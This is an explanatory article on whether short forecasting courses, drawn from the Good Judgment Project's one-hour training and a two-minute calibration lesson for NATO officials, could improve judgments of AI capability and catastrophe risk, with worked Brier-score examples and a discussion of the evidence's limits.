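# Can brief training in forecasting improve judgments about AI risk among policymakers and researchers?

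## Forecasting training, accuracy scores and the kinds of questions asked about AI

Forecasting training is a course, lasting from a few minutes to about an hour, that teaches people to give more accurate probabilities for uncertain events. Psychologists have tested these courses mostly on geopolitical questions, such as whether a leader will lose office or whether two navies will clash before the end of the year. Most of these questions have answers within about a year, so researchers can check whether trained people forecast more accurately than untrained people.

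Policymakers and AI researchers now give probabilities for how capable AI systems will become, how they will affect working life, and whether they could cause a catastrophe. Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomly assigned people to forecasting training and then scored them on AI questions. Whether an hour of training would improve these probabilities therefore has to be judged from evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes. Understanding that evidence takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

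### Tournaments and superforecasters

In a forecasting tournament, people assign numerical probabilities to the same future events, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, so a prediction in those words is very hard to refute. Vague words can also mislead the people who act on them. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of a successful invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs at roughly 30%, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy allegedly took this to mean better odds than 30%, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*.

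Much of the research on forecasting training comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. One early question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran randomized experiments among its volunteers, and its hour-long course is the best-known example of forecasting training.

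After the first year, the project named its 60 top performers, about 2% of the pool, "superforecasters" and placed them in five elite teams of twelve. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) explain in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that the project picked five people from each of twelve experimental conditions. Four of those conditions included no course in probability or scenario thinking, so twenty of the first sixty superforecasters had taken neither. Because superforecasters are chosen for their excellent records, their performance is poor evidence about what a course would do for anyone else.

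The term "superforecaster" is now used a little more broadly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) apply it to people who finished in the top 2% in a given year of the IARPA tournament, and to top performers on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open whom the company behind the site later added. Under either definition, selecting superforecasters requires questions that resolve quickly. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that an organizer with ample resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. Nobody has selected forecasters this way for accuracy over fifty or seventy years, because the outcomes have not happened yet.

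### What a short course teaches

The Good Judgment Project's first probability course took about 45 minutes and included quizzes. It mainly taught trainees to start with a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, and to use how often the event happened in those cases as a starting estimate, or base rate. For example, to forecast whether a prime minister will lose office this year, a trainee would first find out how often prime ministers in a similar position lose office in a year, then adjust for a recent scandal. Trainees also learned to try more than one comparison class, to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and to extrapolate trends with care.

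The rest of the course dealt with common errors. Base-rate neglect is ignoring the comparison class and judging only from the details of the case, such as a scandal. Confirmation bias is looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Overconfidence here means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than one's record justifies. Some courses address overconfidence through practice instead of instruction. Trainees assign probabilities to many factual statements, then see how often they were right when they felt 90% sure.

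### Scoring a forecast

To say that a course improved accuracy, a researcher needs a measure of accuracy. The usual one is the Brier score, after a method that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. For yes/no questions its most common form is

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens, and a forecaster who does worse than 0.25 would have done better to shrug.

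A hypothetical analyst answers five questions, giving each event a probability of either 95% or 5%. Over the analyst's longer record, events given 95% happened only about 80% of the time, and events given 5% happened about 20% of the time. The corrected forecasts therefore replace 95% with 80% and 5% with 20%.

| Question | Did it happen? | First forecast | Squared gap | Corrected forecast | Squared gap |
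|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 4 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 5 | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.1825 | | 0.16 |

The correction makes the analyst's score slightly worse on four of the five questions and much better on the third. The average score improves, falling by about 12%, only because the probabilities are less extreme. The analyst has learned nothing new about any of the five events and still rates the wrong outcome as more likely on the third question.

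Hedging every forecast toward 50% would not work either. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term reflects luck, which the forecaster cannot change. The first penalizes the gap between p and q, and is zero only when they are equal. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper" because forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Brier made the same point to meteorologists, warning that those who forecast only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it would fool only themselves.

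Brier scores are published on two scales. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the result for every possible outcome, so a yes/no question counts twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", and scores run from 0 to 2. Mellers and colleagues used that version in their 2014 paper. On that scale, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same forecast scores 0.01 or 0.81, and always answering 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.5. Percentage improvements are the same on both scales, but readers need to know which scale each study used before comparing raw scores.

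A single score also combines two skills. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Discrimination, which some papers call "resolution", is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Brier illustrated his score with ten actual rain forecasts from a period when it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have had perfect calibration, since it rained on 30% of the days, but no discrimination, and would have scored 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who said 40% on each wet day and 30% on each dry day would have distinguished them perfectly but had poor calibration, because it rained every time the forecast was 40%, and would have scored 0.17. The real forecaster, who had a fair amount of both skills, scored about 0.095.

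A short course can give general advice about overconfidence, which can improve people's calibration even if they know nothing about the subject. Discrimination usually requires subject knowledge, which an AI researcher may already have but an official is unlikely to gain in an hour.

### Three kinds of AI question

Questions about AI differ enormously in how soon, and how cleanly, anyone can score the answers.

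Of the questions asked about AI, those about benchmarks and capabilities look most like the ones in the IARPA tournament, because a published number settles them, usually within months or a few years. Murphy and colleagues, who survey a panel of AI experts about once a month, asked the panel to forecast the highest accuracy that any AI model would reach by given dates on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might occupy a mathematics PhD student for several days. A later survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked for the longest "time horizon" that any AI system would have at the end of 2026. The evaluation group METR measures this horizon as the length of software task, in hours of human expert effort, that a system can complete with 80% success.

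Questions about social effects take more like a decade to resolve. The same panel has forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist by 2030, AI's share of US electricity use, and where AI will stand in 2040 on a scale of technologies that runs from minor conveniences to the rise of humans. Such effects can also be hard to measure. For the work-hours question, panelists were given a starting value of 2% from an early version of an economics paper, but a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. If economists cannot pin down the present value, a forecaster may lose points in 2030 for reasons that have little to do with foresight. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also find that much apparent disagreement about AI timelines comes from people forecasting different things, such as technical capability,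 deployment or the transformation of society.

The third kind asks about catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put such questions to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe. People usually have these questions in mind when they speak of AI risk, but they are the worst suited to scoring. A forecast that gives extinction a 10% chance can't be scored until 2100. Even then, it can be scored only if extinction hasn't happened, so the lowest forecast always gets the best score, whether or not it was the most reasonable when it was made. Scoring only the cases in which an extreme event did occur creates the opposite bias, favouring forecasters who overstate its probability. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of language models on simulated worlds, was designed to avoid this second bias.

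### Four steps from a trained volunteer to a better AI-risk estimate

A course that makes volunteers more accurate about elections and border clashes may not improve an official's or a researcher's judgment of AI risk. The benefit would have to carry over to different people, to questions about AI, to long horizons and to rare events. Existing studies test different steps; for example, a trial with national security officials bears on the first, and a set of 25-year forecasts bears on the third. The XPT covered AI, long horizons and rare events together, but its participants were superforecasters and experts, and it did not test training.

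The first step is to generalize from volunteers to officials and researchers. The volunteers in the 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues needed at least a bachelor's degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education, and they took about two hours of psychological and political tests before making a forecast. People who forecast for a small payment and a place on a leader board presumably enjoy it, but an official on a compulsory training day may not. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, while officials and researchers can't skip the questions their work requires them to answer. Officials and researchers may also have public positions to defend.

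The second step, from geopolitics to AI, is difficult because forecasters have to choose a comparison class, a set of similar past events. There are many past elections and ceasefires, but it is much less clear whether to compare the development of a machine more capable than people to a new general-purpose technology, a new weapon or the arrival of a more intelligent species. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no comparison class is ever clearly correct, and that in practice the choice depends on the analyst's intuition. It places events along a spectrum, where past experience is a very reliable guide to coin tosses and a good enough one for car insurance, but the choice of class gets less clear with geopolitics. Forecasting researchers reply that geopolitical events also look unique until someone finds the right class for them.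 No country had ever left the eurozone when forecasters considered a Greek exit in 2015, but Tetlock has argued that one could still treat it as an instance of something broader. This reply is convincing for a question about next year's benchmark scores, since forecasters can consult past scores. It is much less convincing for extinction, where two sensible people can both follow their training, pick different classes and end up with estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

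The questions also differ in how long they stay open. In the tournament's first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, while a question about 2100 stays open for more than seventy years. Forecasters can discover short-run errors while they still remember their reasoning, but this is rarely possible with long-run errors, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a partial substitute. Organizers split skilled forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer, which gives feedback within days. This measures how well forecasters predict what other forecasters will say, which is called intersubjective accuracy. Its inventors call it a silver standard and want it checked against real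 outcomes wherever those exist, which is wise because two teams can predict each other perfectly and both be wrong about the world.

The last step is from common events to very rare ones, where the Brier score is of little help. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the estimate is ten times too high, but the expected penalty by the formula above is only 0.000081. The expected penalty for saying 50% when the truth is 40% is 0.01, over a hundred times as much. A tournament would need a vast number of resolved questions about rare events before anyone could tell the two disaster forecasts apart by their scores. According to *ForecastBench-Sim*, tournaments have not yet been able to assess accuracy on low-probability questions about long-run risks. Karger and colleagues recommend separate exercises, set in simulated worlds, for practising with probabilities below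 1%.

Ordinary training could even make estimates of very small probabilities worse. The analyst in the table corrected overconfidence by moving 5% up to 20%. Shrinking the log-odds (the scale statisticians usually use for such adjustments) by the same proportion would turn an estimate of one in a thousand into nearly 4%. That might be an improvement or a gross exaggeration, and we could not tell which from a good record of forecasting elections.

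## The one-hour course of the Good Judgment Project, 2011 to 2015

For four years, the Good Judgment Project gave a short course to some of its volunteers but not others, and compared how accurately the two groups forecast. Chang and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the trained group forecast more accurately every year, by 6% to 12%. How relevant this is to AI risk depends largely on whether the course improved people's judgment or mainly got them to follow the news more closely.

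### Recruitment and scoring

The project recruited forecasters through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, blogs and word of mouth. From the third year it also took in people from other teams in the IARPA programme and people who had seen the press coverage. About 83% of the forecasters were men. Recruits took entry tests of numeracy, reasoning and open-mindedness, and the project then randomly assigned them to a course or to a control group that took no course. Those who came back the next year normally stayed in the same group, so someone who spent several years in a course group presumably took several versions of the course.

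The project also varied how people worked. In year 1, some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams. Mellers and colleagues analysed all three arrangements for the first two years. The four-year results from Chang and colleagues seem to cover only people who worked alone.

Each year forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental ballistic missile by a given date. They earned up to $250 in gift certificates for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy, and could see how they ranked within their experimental condition.

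The project scored each forecast on every day it stood and averaged the daily scores. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance for the first 60 days of a 100-day question, lowers this to 10% for the last 40 days, and the event never happens. On the project's 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, each of the first 60 days scores 0.32 and each of the last 40 scores 0.02, for an average of 0.20. Someone who stayed at 40% throughout would score 0.32. People could therefore improve their scores just by noticing that time was running out and lowering their forecasts.

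Raw averages would also flatter anyone who picked easy questions, so the researchers standardized the scores within each question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give the usual formula, which in simplified notation is

z = (B − M) / S

where B is one forecaster's average daily score on the question, M is the mean of such scores among the forecasters in the comparison, and S is their standard deviation. For example, a score of 0.30 becomes −1 on a hard question with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The same 0.30 becomes +1 on an easy question with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Lower is still better.

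Chang and colleagues analysed only people who had answered more than 30 questions in the year. The rest got no payment and no invitation to return, and the researchers suspected that these people had not taken the task seriously.

### CHAMPS KNOW, letter by letter

The designers summed up the course's lessons in an acronym, which began as CHAMP and grew.

| Letter | Year 1 | Years 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
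| C | Comparison classes | Comparison classes |
| H | Historical trends | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Averaging | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical models | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Predictable biases | Post-mortem analysis |
| S | | Select the right questions (year 3) or the right level of effort for each question (year 4) |
| K | | Know the power players |
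| N | | Norms and protocols |
| O | | Other perspectives |
| W | | Wildcards |

The letter C kept the same meaning throughout. H first stood for the cautious use of historical data and later for the search for information in general. A came to stand for revising a forecast as evidence arrives, and P for reviewing a forecast once the outcome is known. M stood for formal models, which the course recommended to those who could use them. The course still covered averaging and biases after no letter stood for them.

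The S lesson was the most tactical. In year 3 the course taught trainees to look for questions on which they had an advantage, and in year 4 to decide how much effort each question deserved. The last four letters covered politics: who holds power and what they want, how institutions constrain them, how people in other political positions see the situation, and what shocks might disrupt it.

In year 1 the project also offered an alternative course in scenario thinking, with the acronym QUEST. Its trainees learned to keep their probabilities consistent, challenge their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases before settling on a range of possible outcomes. Intelligence agencies already gave their analysts very similar training. In year 2 the project merged the two courses and added graphics and more quizzes. It added the political module in year 3, and in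 year 4 it moved the whole course to its own web platform and illustrated almost everything.

### The gains in each year

| Year and course | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Trained score | Untrained score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 119 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 10% |
| 1, scenarios | 113 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 205 | 194 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 12% |
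| 3, CHAMPS KNOW | 97 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 6% |
| 4, CHAMPS KNOW | 102 | 131 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year. The range of 6% to 11% in the paper's abstract leaves out the 12% found in year 2. Chang and colleagues also swap the labels of the two year 4 groups in their text, which makes the trained group appear less accurate, but their tables label the groups correctly.

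In year 4, the average standardized Brier scores of trained and untrained forecasters differed by 0.07, or about a quarter of a standard deviation among the untrained. If scores followed a bell curve, the average trained forecaster would have beaten about 61% of untrained forecasters, compared with 50% if the course had no effect. In year 2, the figure would have been about 73%. Gains were smaller in the last two years, when the courses were longer and better produced, but the questions and many of the forecasters had also changed.

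Working in a team helped more than the course did. Mellers and colleagues report scores, where lower is better, for the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. In year 2, people working alone scored 0.39 without training and 0.36 with it, while untrained people in teams scored 0.32. Superforecasters, who worked in elite teams, scored 0.19. The 0.03 improvement with the one-hour course was small compared with the 0.20 gap between untrained people working alone and superforecasters.

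The results for first-time trainees matter most for an official or a researcher. Everyone was new in year 1, and the gain was clear. In the next three years, newcomers gained 10%, 3% and 7%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own, although the groups were small. Returning forecasters gained 13% in year 2 and 9% in year 3, but they had chosen to come back, and most had probably seen the lessons before.

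The thirty-question rule is another reason for caution, because it removed people after random assignment. In year 1 it left 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups, and Mellers and colleagues found that trained people attempted fewer questions. If the course discouraged its less motivated students, the rule may have removed them and made the course look more effective than it was. But this probably explains little of the gain. The gain was the largest of the four years in year 2, when the rule removed few people. The project had assigned slightly more than 200 people to each condition that year, and 205 trained and 194 untrained forecasters remained in the analysis. Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit in year 1 when they analysed nearly all of the 1,593 people who had started outside the project's prediction markets.

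The control group got no course, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of having been trained in something. Trainees may have felt that more was expected of them. Two quite different courses produced almost the same gain in year 1, which slightly supports that explanation. In their larger sample, though, Mellers and colleagues found that probability training beat scenario training, which beat no training. The trained group also reported working no more than the control group in year 4, at 3.7 hours a week against 4.1.

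### Confidence and knowledge

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, compared forecasters' confidence with their accuracy, using 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people over the first three years. For each forecast, they took the outcome that the person considered most likely. They measured overconfidence as the average probability people gave to these outcomes minus the percentage of them that occurred.

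Untrained people working alone were 64.9% confident on average and right 60.7% of the time, so they were overconfident by about four percentage points. Trained people working alone were 63.5% confident and right 61.5% of the time, a gap of two points. In teams, training cut the gap from 2.8 points to 0.7. Most of the improvement came from lower confidence, and the rest from picking the right outcome more often. The scenario course did not reduce overconfidence, which suggests that the content of the probability course mattered.

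Trained forecasters remained less overconfident many months after the course, which surprised Moore and colleagues, who had expected the effect to fade. In two earlier experiments they describe, people spent 12 and 22 hours in test sessions, but the benefits shrank over time and carried over poorly to other tasks.

Training did not eliminate overconfidence in the most extreme forecasts. Across the whole sample, forecasters said they were certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, but those outcomes occurred only 84% of the time. Accuracy dropped for forecasts near 100% in every group, trained and untrained. This limitation matters for AI risk because people who disagree about it often disagree about whether a probability is tiny or close to certain.

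Besides improving calibration, training improved discrimination in both of the years Mellers and colleagues studied, and the statistical evidence was stronger for discrimination. This is surprising because the course taught almost no subject matter in its first two years. The forecasters had months to work on a question, and most of them spent several hours a week reading the news, so the course may have helped them decide what to look up. That would be less useful to someone who has to give a probability in a meeting.

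Forecasters in this tournament who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not much more accurate or better calibrated on it. These volunteers were not professional experts, so the finding doesn't settle how AI researchers would do. Moore and colleagues also cite Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, who were overconfident by 12 points on average and by more than 20 on long-term questions in their own fields. If AI researchers are like those experts, they are more overconfident than the volunteers were, and a course might help them more, though they might also be more resistant to it.

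### Which lessons went with accuracy

In year 4, the project added ten tick boxes, one for each lesson, to the form on which trained forecasters explained their forecasts. These forecasters wrote 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one box on 69% of them. Chang and colleagues then compared the scores of the forecasts according to which lessons were ticked.

| Lesson ticked | Explanations | Average score |
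|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right level of effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| No lesson ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms and protocols | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
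| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| Untrained forecasters' explanations | 6,622 | 0.49 |

When the researchers analysed all ten lessons together, only three had a statistically significant link with accuracy. Comparison classes were associated with better scores, while post-mortems and "other perspectives" were associated with worse ones. The researchers then excluded the two lessons linked to worse scores and compared the remaining probability lessons with the remaining political ones. The probability lessons were associated with better scores, and the political lessons made no detectable difference.

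The tick boxes are not good evidence that a course could teach comparison classes and drop the rest, because trainees decided for themselves which boxes to tick. They presumably ticked "comparison classes" when a good class was available, as it is for elections and missile tests, and such questions may be easier anyway. Better forecasters may also have ticked that box more often. Correlations like this can mislead badly, as they do with post-mortems, which people usually write after a forecast has gone wrong. Post-mortems are therefore associated with worse forecasts without causing them.

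The analysis also treated every explanation as independent, although one person could write dozens, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are. Every trainee learned all ten lessons. To find out what each lesson contributes, the project would have had to give different trainees different parts of the course, which it did not do after year 1 because its aim was to win the tournament. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the other lessons played no role.

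A forecast based on a good comparison class can still score badly on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate for earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. The 20% forecast may still have been sensible, because events given that probability should happen one time in five. It takes many resolved questions to tell a bad method from bad luck, and the short-term AI forecasts from 2022 provide a few for testing comparison classes.

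### Practice, experience and fresh news

Previous participation alone did not make people more accurate. In year 2, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39. In year 3, the untrained veterans did worse than the newcomers, at 0.36 against 0.33. The project had promoted the best performers out of these groups, which may have made the veterans' results slightly worse. Moore and colleagues also found that calibration did not improve with a second or third year in the tournament. These results weaken the case that officials will become good forecasters by making many forecasts.

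People who returned to the same question more often did tend to score better. Chang and colleagues call this "targeted practice" and measure it by a person's average number of forecasts per question. Trained people did more of it than the control group every year, especially in year 3, when they averaged 4.27 forecasts per question and the control group averaged 1.90. Their total number of forecasts was no higher, so they were concentrating on fewer questions. Year 3 was the first year in which selecting questions and updating forecasts each had a letter in the course's acronym.

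Chang and colleagues then estimated how much of the benefit of training came from this extra updating. In years 1 and 3, it accounted for about 0.02 on the standardized scale, or roughly a fifth of the gap between the groups. In years 2 and 4 they found no significant effect, although their discussion claims support from three of the four years. People were not randomly assigned to update more often, so even the positive results could reflect the kind of people who update often rather than the updating itself.

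A commenter in the forum thread *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?* pointed out that a forecaster who returns to a question can use information, such as a new poll, that did not exist when the question opened. The gains attributed to practice could therefore occur without any improvement in judgment. The commenter wanted to see results for people's first forecasts alone but could not find any.

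Mellers and colleagues report scores for forecasts made in a question's first week, when there had been little time for news to arrive. Lower scores are better. Among people working alone, those with probability training scored 0.40 in year 1 and those without it 0.44. In year 2 the scores were 0.42 and 0.46. Both differences are improvements of about 9%. But trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week of year 2's questions, scoring 0.40 against 0.38, and the first-week benefit across all forecasters that year was not statistically significant. Training still predicted better scores after Mellers and colleagues allowed for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of updates. Fresh news therefore probably accounts for some of the gain but not all of it.

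### The dispute over choosing questions and timing

Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) later challenged the size of the effect more seriously in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*. They reanalysed the first two years with item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests. It estimates each person's ability and the properties of each question together, so a good answer counts for more on some questions than on others. They also controlled for features of the tournament that they considered separate from ability. These changes largely eliminated the effects of training and teams in some models, reduced them in others, and in some cases reversed them, so that training appeared to make people worse at forecasting.

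These features include which questions people chose and when they answered. Standardizing scores within a question does not correct for timing, because each person's score covered only the days when they had a forecast in place. Someone who waited until a week before the deadline would avoid being scored on the early days, when everyone knew less.

Mellers rejects the conclusion in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*. Mellers argues that accurate forecasters need to be skilled at choosing questions and timing forecasts, so a model that controls for these skills removes part of what it should measure. The objection has statistical merit, because if a course improves scores by teaching people to choose questions and update forecasts, holding both constant will hide a real effect of the course.

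That defence works for a tournament, but it is much weaker for AI risk. An official who has to judge the chance of an AI catastrophe can't swap the question for an easier one or wait until shortly before 2100 to answer. The official needs to give a good estimate today, on a question that somebody else has chosen. Hauenstein and colleagues tried to isolate something closer to this skill, and their results are a reason to expect a gain smaller than 6% to 12% from a course for policy staff, even before considering the change of subject.

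Mellers has proposed to settle the dispute through an adversarial collaboration, a study that the two sides would run together. All participants would answer the same questions within the same period, and the researchers would vary training and teamwork as before. The Mack Institute, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lists the study as a funded proposal.

### Volunteers, feedback and the choice of questions

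One group of researchers designed the course, ran the experiment and published the results, and many of the same volunteers appear in more than one year, so the four years are not independent replications. A later trial gave national security officials a far shorter course. Records from courses that people sign up for would not substitute for an independent replication, because keen and careful people are more likely to sign up. Atanasov and Himmelstein list the completion of optional training among the signs that can help an organizer spot skilled forecasters.

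In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) found that the 743 volunteers they studied were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. AI researchers and senior officials presumably are too, so in that respect the volunteers may represent them better than the general public would. It also helps that Chang and colleagues found little sign that training worked better for some volunteers than for others. The one exception was in year 1, when those with higher test scores gained slightly less from the scenario course. The volunteers were also unusually motivated, which is a bigger worry than their ability.

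The project also showed forecasters their scores once the first ten questions had closed, and updated them each time another closed. The control group got the same feedback, so feedback can't explain the difference between the groups, but Moore and colleagues suspect that it helped trainees retain what they had learned. A course on AI risk could offer such feedback on benchmark questions, and trainees might carry the habits over to the long-run questions, though no result from this tournament shows that they would.

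Some of the course was useful mainly for the contest. The advice to select the right questions made sense because forecasters working alone who skipped a question received the median score of their condition on the leader board, so they did best to answer only where they expected to beat the median. The researchers left the filled-in median scores out of their analysis. The advice has no obvious use for a civil servant with a list of risks to assess.

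IARPA's choice of questions may matter most. It wanted difficult ones and considered events with a probability below 10% or above 90% too easy. The evidence that the course works therefore comes mainly from events of middling probability, where wrongly moving a forecast towards 50% adds little error. Many estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction fall in the range that the tournament tried to avoid.

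## Two minutes of training for national security officials

The Good Judgment Project trained volunteers, but Jeffrey Friedman, who teaches government at Dartmouth College, tested a much shorter lesson on people whose jobs require them to judge uncertain events. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) reports on 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. A randomly chosen group first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored about 6% better than the officials who went straight to the questions, but they would have scored better still by answering 50% every time.

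### How sure the officials were

Friedman ran the surveys in 19 sessions from 2015 to 2023, at the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three quarters of the participants were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. The colleges made the survey part of their core teaching in return for individual feedback for participants, and in most sessions more than 90% of the class took part, so the sample probably includes many people who would never have signed up for a forecasting tournament.

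Each survey contained 30 to 40 questions about military, political and economic affairs, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Officials estimated the probability that each statement was true. Most statements concerned facts that could be looked up, though the instructions told officials not to do so, and a few were forecasts. Officials couldn't choose the easy questions or wait for fresh news, so Hauenstein and colleagues' objection to the one-hour course's results doesn't apply here.

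The officials were far too sure of themselves. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they expressed certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Professional experience seems to have helped little, since members of the public who took one War College class's survey online were about as overconfident as the officials. In *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*, Dartmouth's Friedman mentions finding similar biases among undergraduates, master's students and financial professionals. It would be surprising if AI researchers did not share them, although none of these samples tested that group.

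The average Brier score was 0.280 on the 0-to-1 scale, and about 68% of officials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% every time. They knew something, since the statements they rated 90% likely were true much more often than the ones they rated 10% likely. But overconfidence worsened their scores by roughly as much as their knowledge improved them. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

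### The effect of the lesson

The lesson showed officials a graph comparing the probabilities that earlier groups had assigned to statements with how often those statements were true. It explained that almost everyone in those groups would have scored better if they had been less certain. The lesson was too short to teach much else, such as how to find a comparison class.

| | Lesson | No lesson |
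|---|---|---|
| Officials | 689 | 643 |
| Average Brier score | 0.274 | 0.291 |
| Average distance of answers from 50% | 23 points | 28 points |

The improvement was about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the one-hour course's effect in its final year. This comparison may overstate the value of the two-minute training, because the officials started out so overconfident that almost any push toward caution would have helped them.

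Even with the lesson, officials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The lesson closed about two fifths of the gap between 0.291, the score without it, and 0.25. Always answering 50% would be useless as advice, but the comparison shows that overconfidence still worsened the trained officials' scores more than their knowledge improved them.

Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to the officials' lower certainty, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 148%. Because the interval includes values above 100%, lower certainty may account for all of the gain and also have offset some small harm elsewhere. In a simplified example, an official always gives 78% to whichever answer seems likelier and is right 57% of the time, for an expected Brier score of 0.289. If the official lowers every 78% to 73% and gets the same questions right, the score improves to 0.271.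 Both scores are close to the real averages. Lowering every estimate to 57% would make the official perfectly calibrated but improve the score only to 0.245, and the official would have to learn more about the world to do much better.

The lesson also closely matched the test, since officials learned how people like them had done on one kind of quiz and then immediately took the same kind. A trainer could write a similar lesson about AI benchmarks after collecting enough resolved forecasts, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. If an official gives an AI disaster a 5% chance, learning that colleagues were overconfident about defence spending doesn't reveal whether 5% is too low or too high.

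Each official took only one survey, so the trial can't show how long the effect lasts. Friedman acknowledges that some lessons may only temporarily prime people to think a certain way, without improving their skills, and that officials may be unusually receptive in a classroom. Surveys repeated over months would help settle both points. According to Dartmouth, the colleges have already built the training into their core curricula. This is reasonable because the training takes so little time, but officials' added caution may not last six months or carry over to meetings on other subjects.

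### Believing the statement in the question

The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they were asked about. Their 90% answers were too high by 33 percentage points, while their 10% answers were too low by only 22. The wording of the questions could have caused this difference, so Friedman wrote opposite versions of 280 questions and randomly chose which version each official saw. For example, some officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie was possible. Across all the pairs, they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the 280 pairs.

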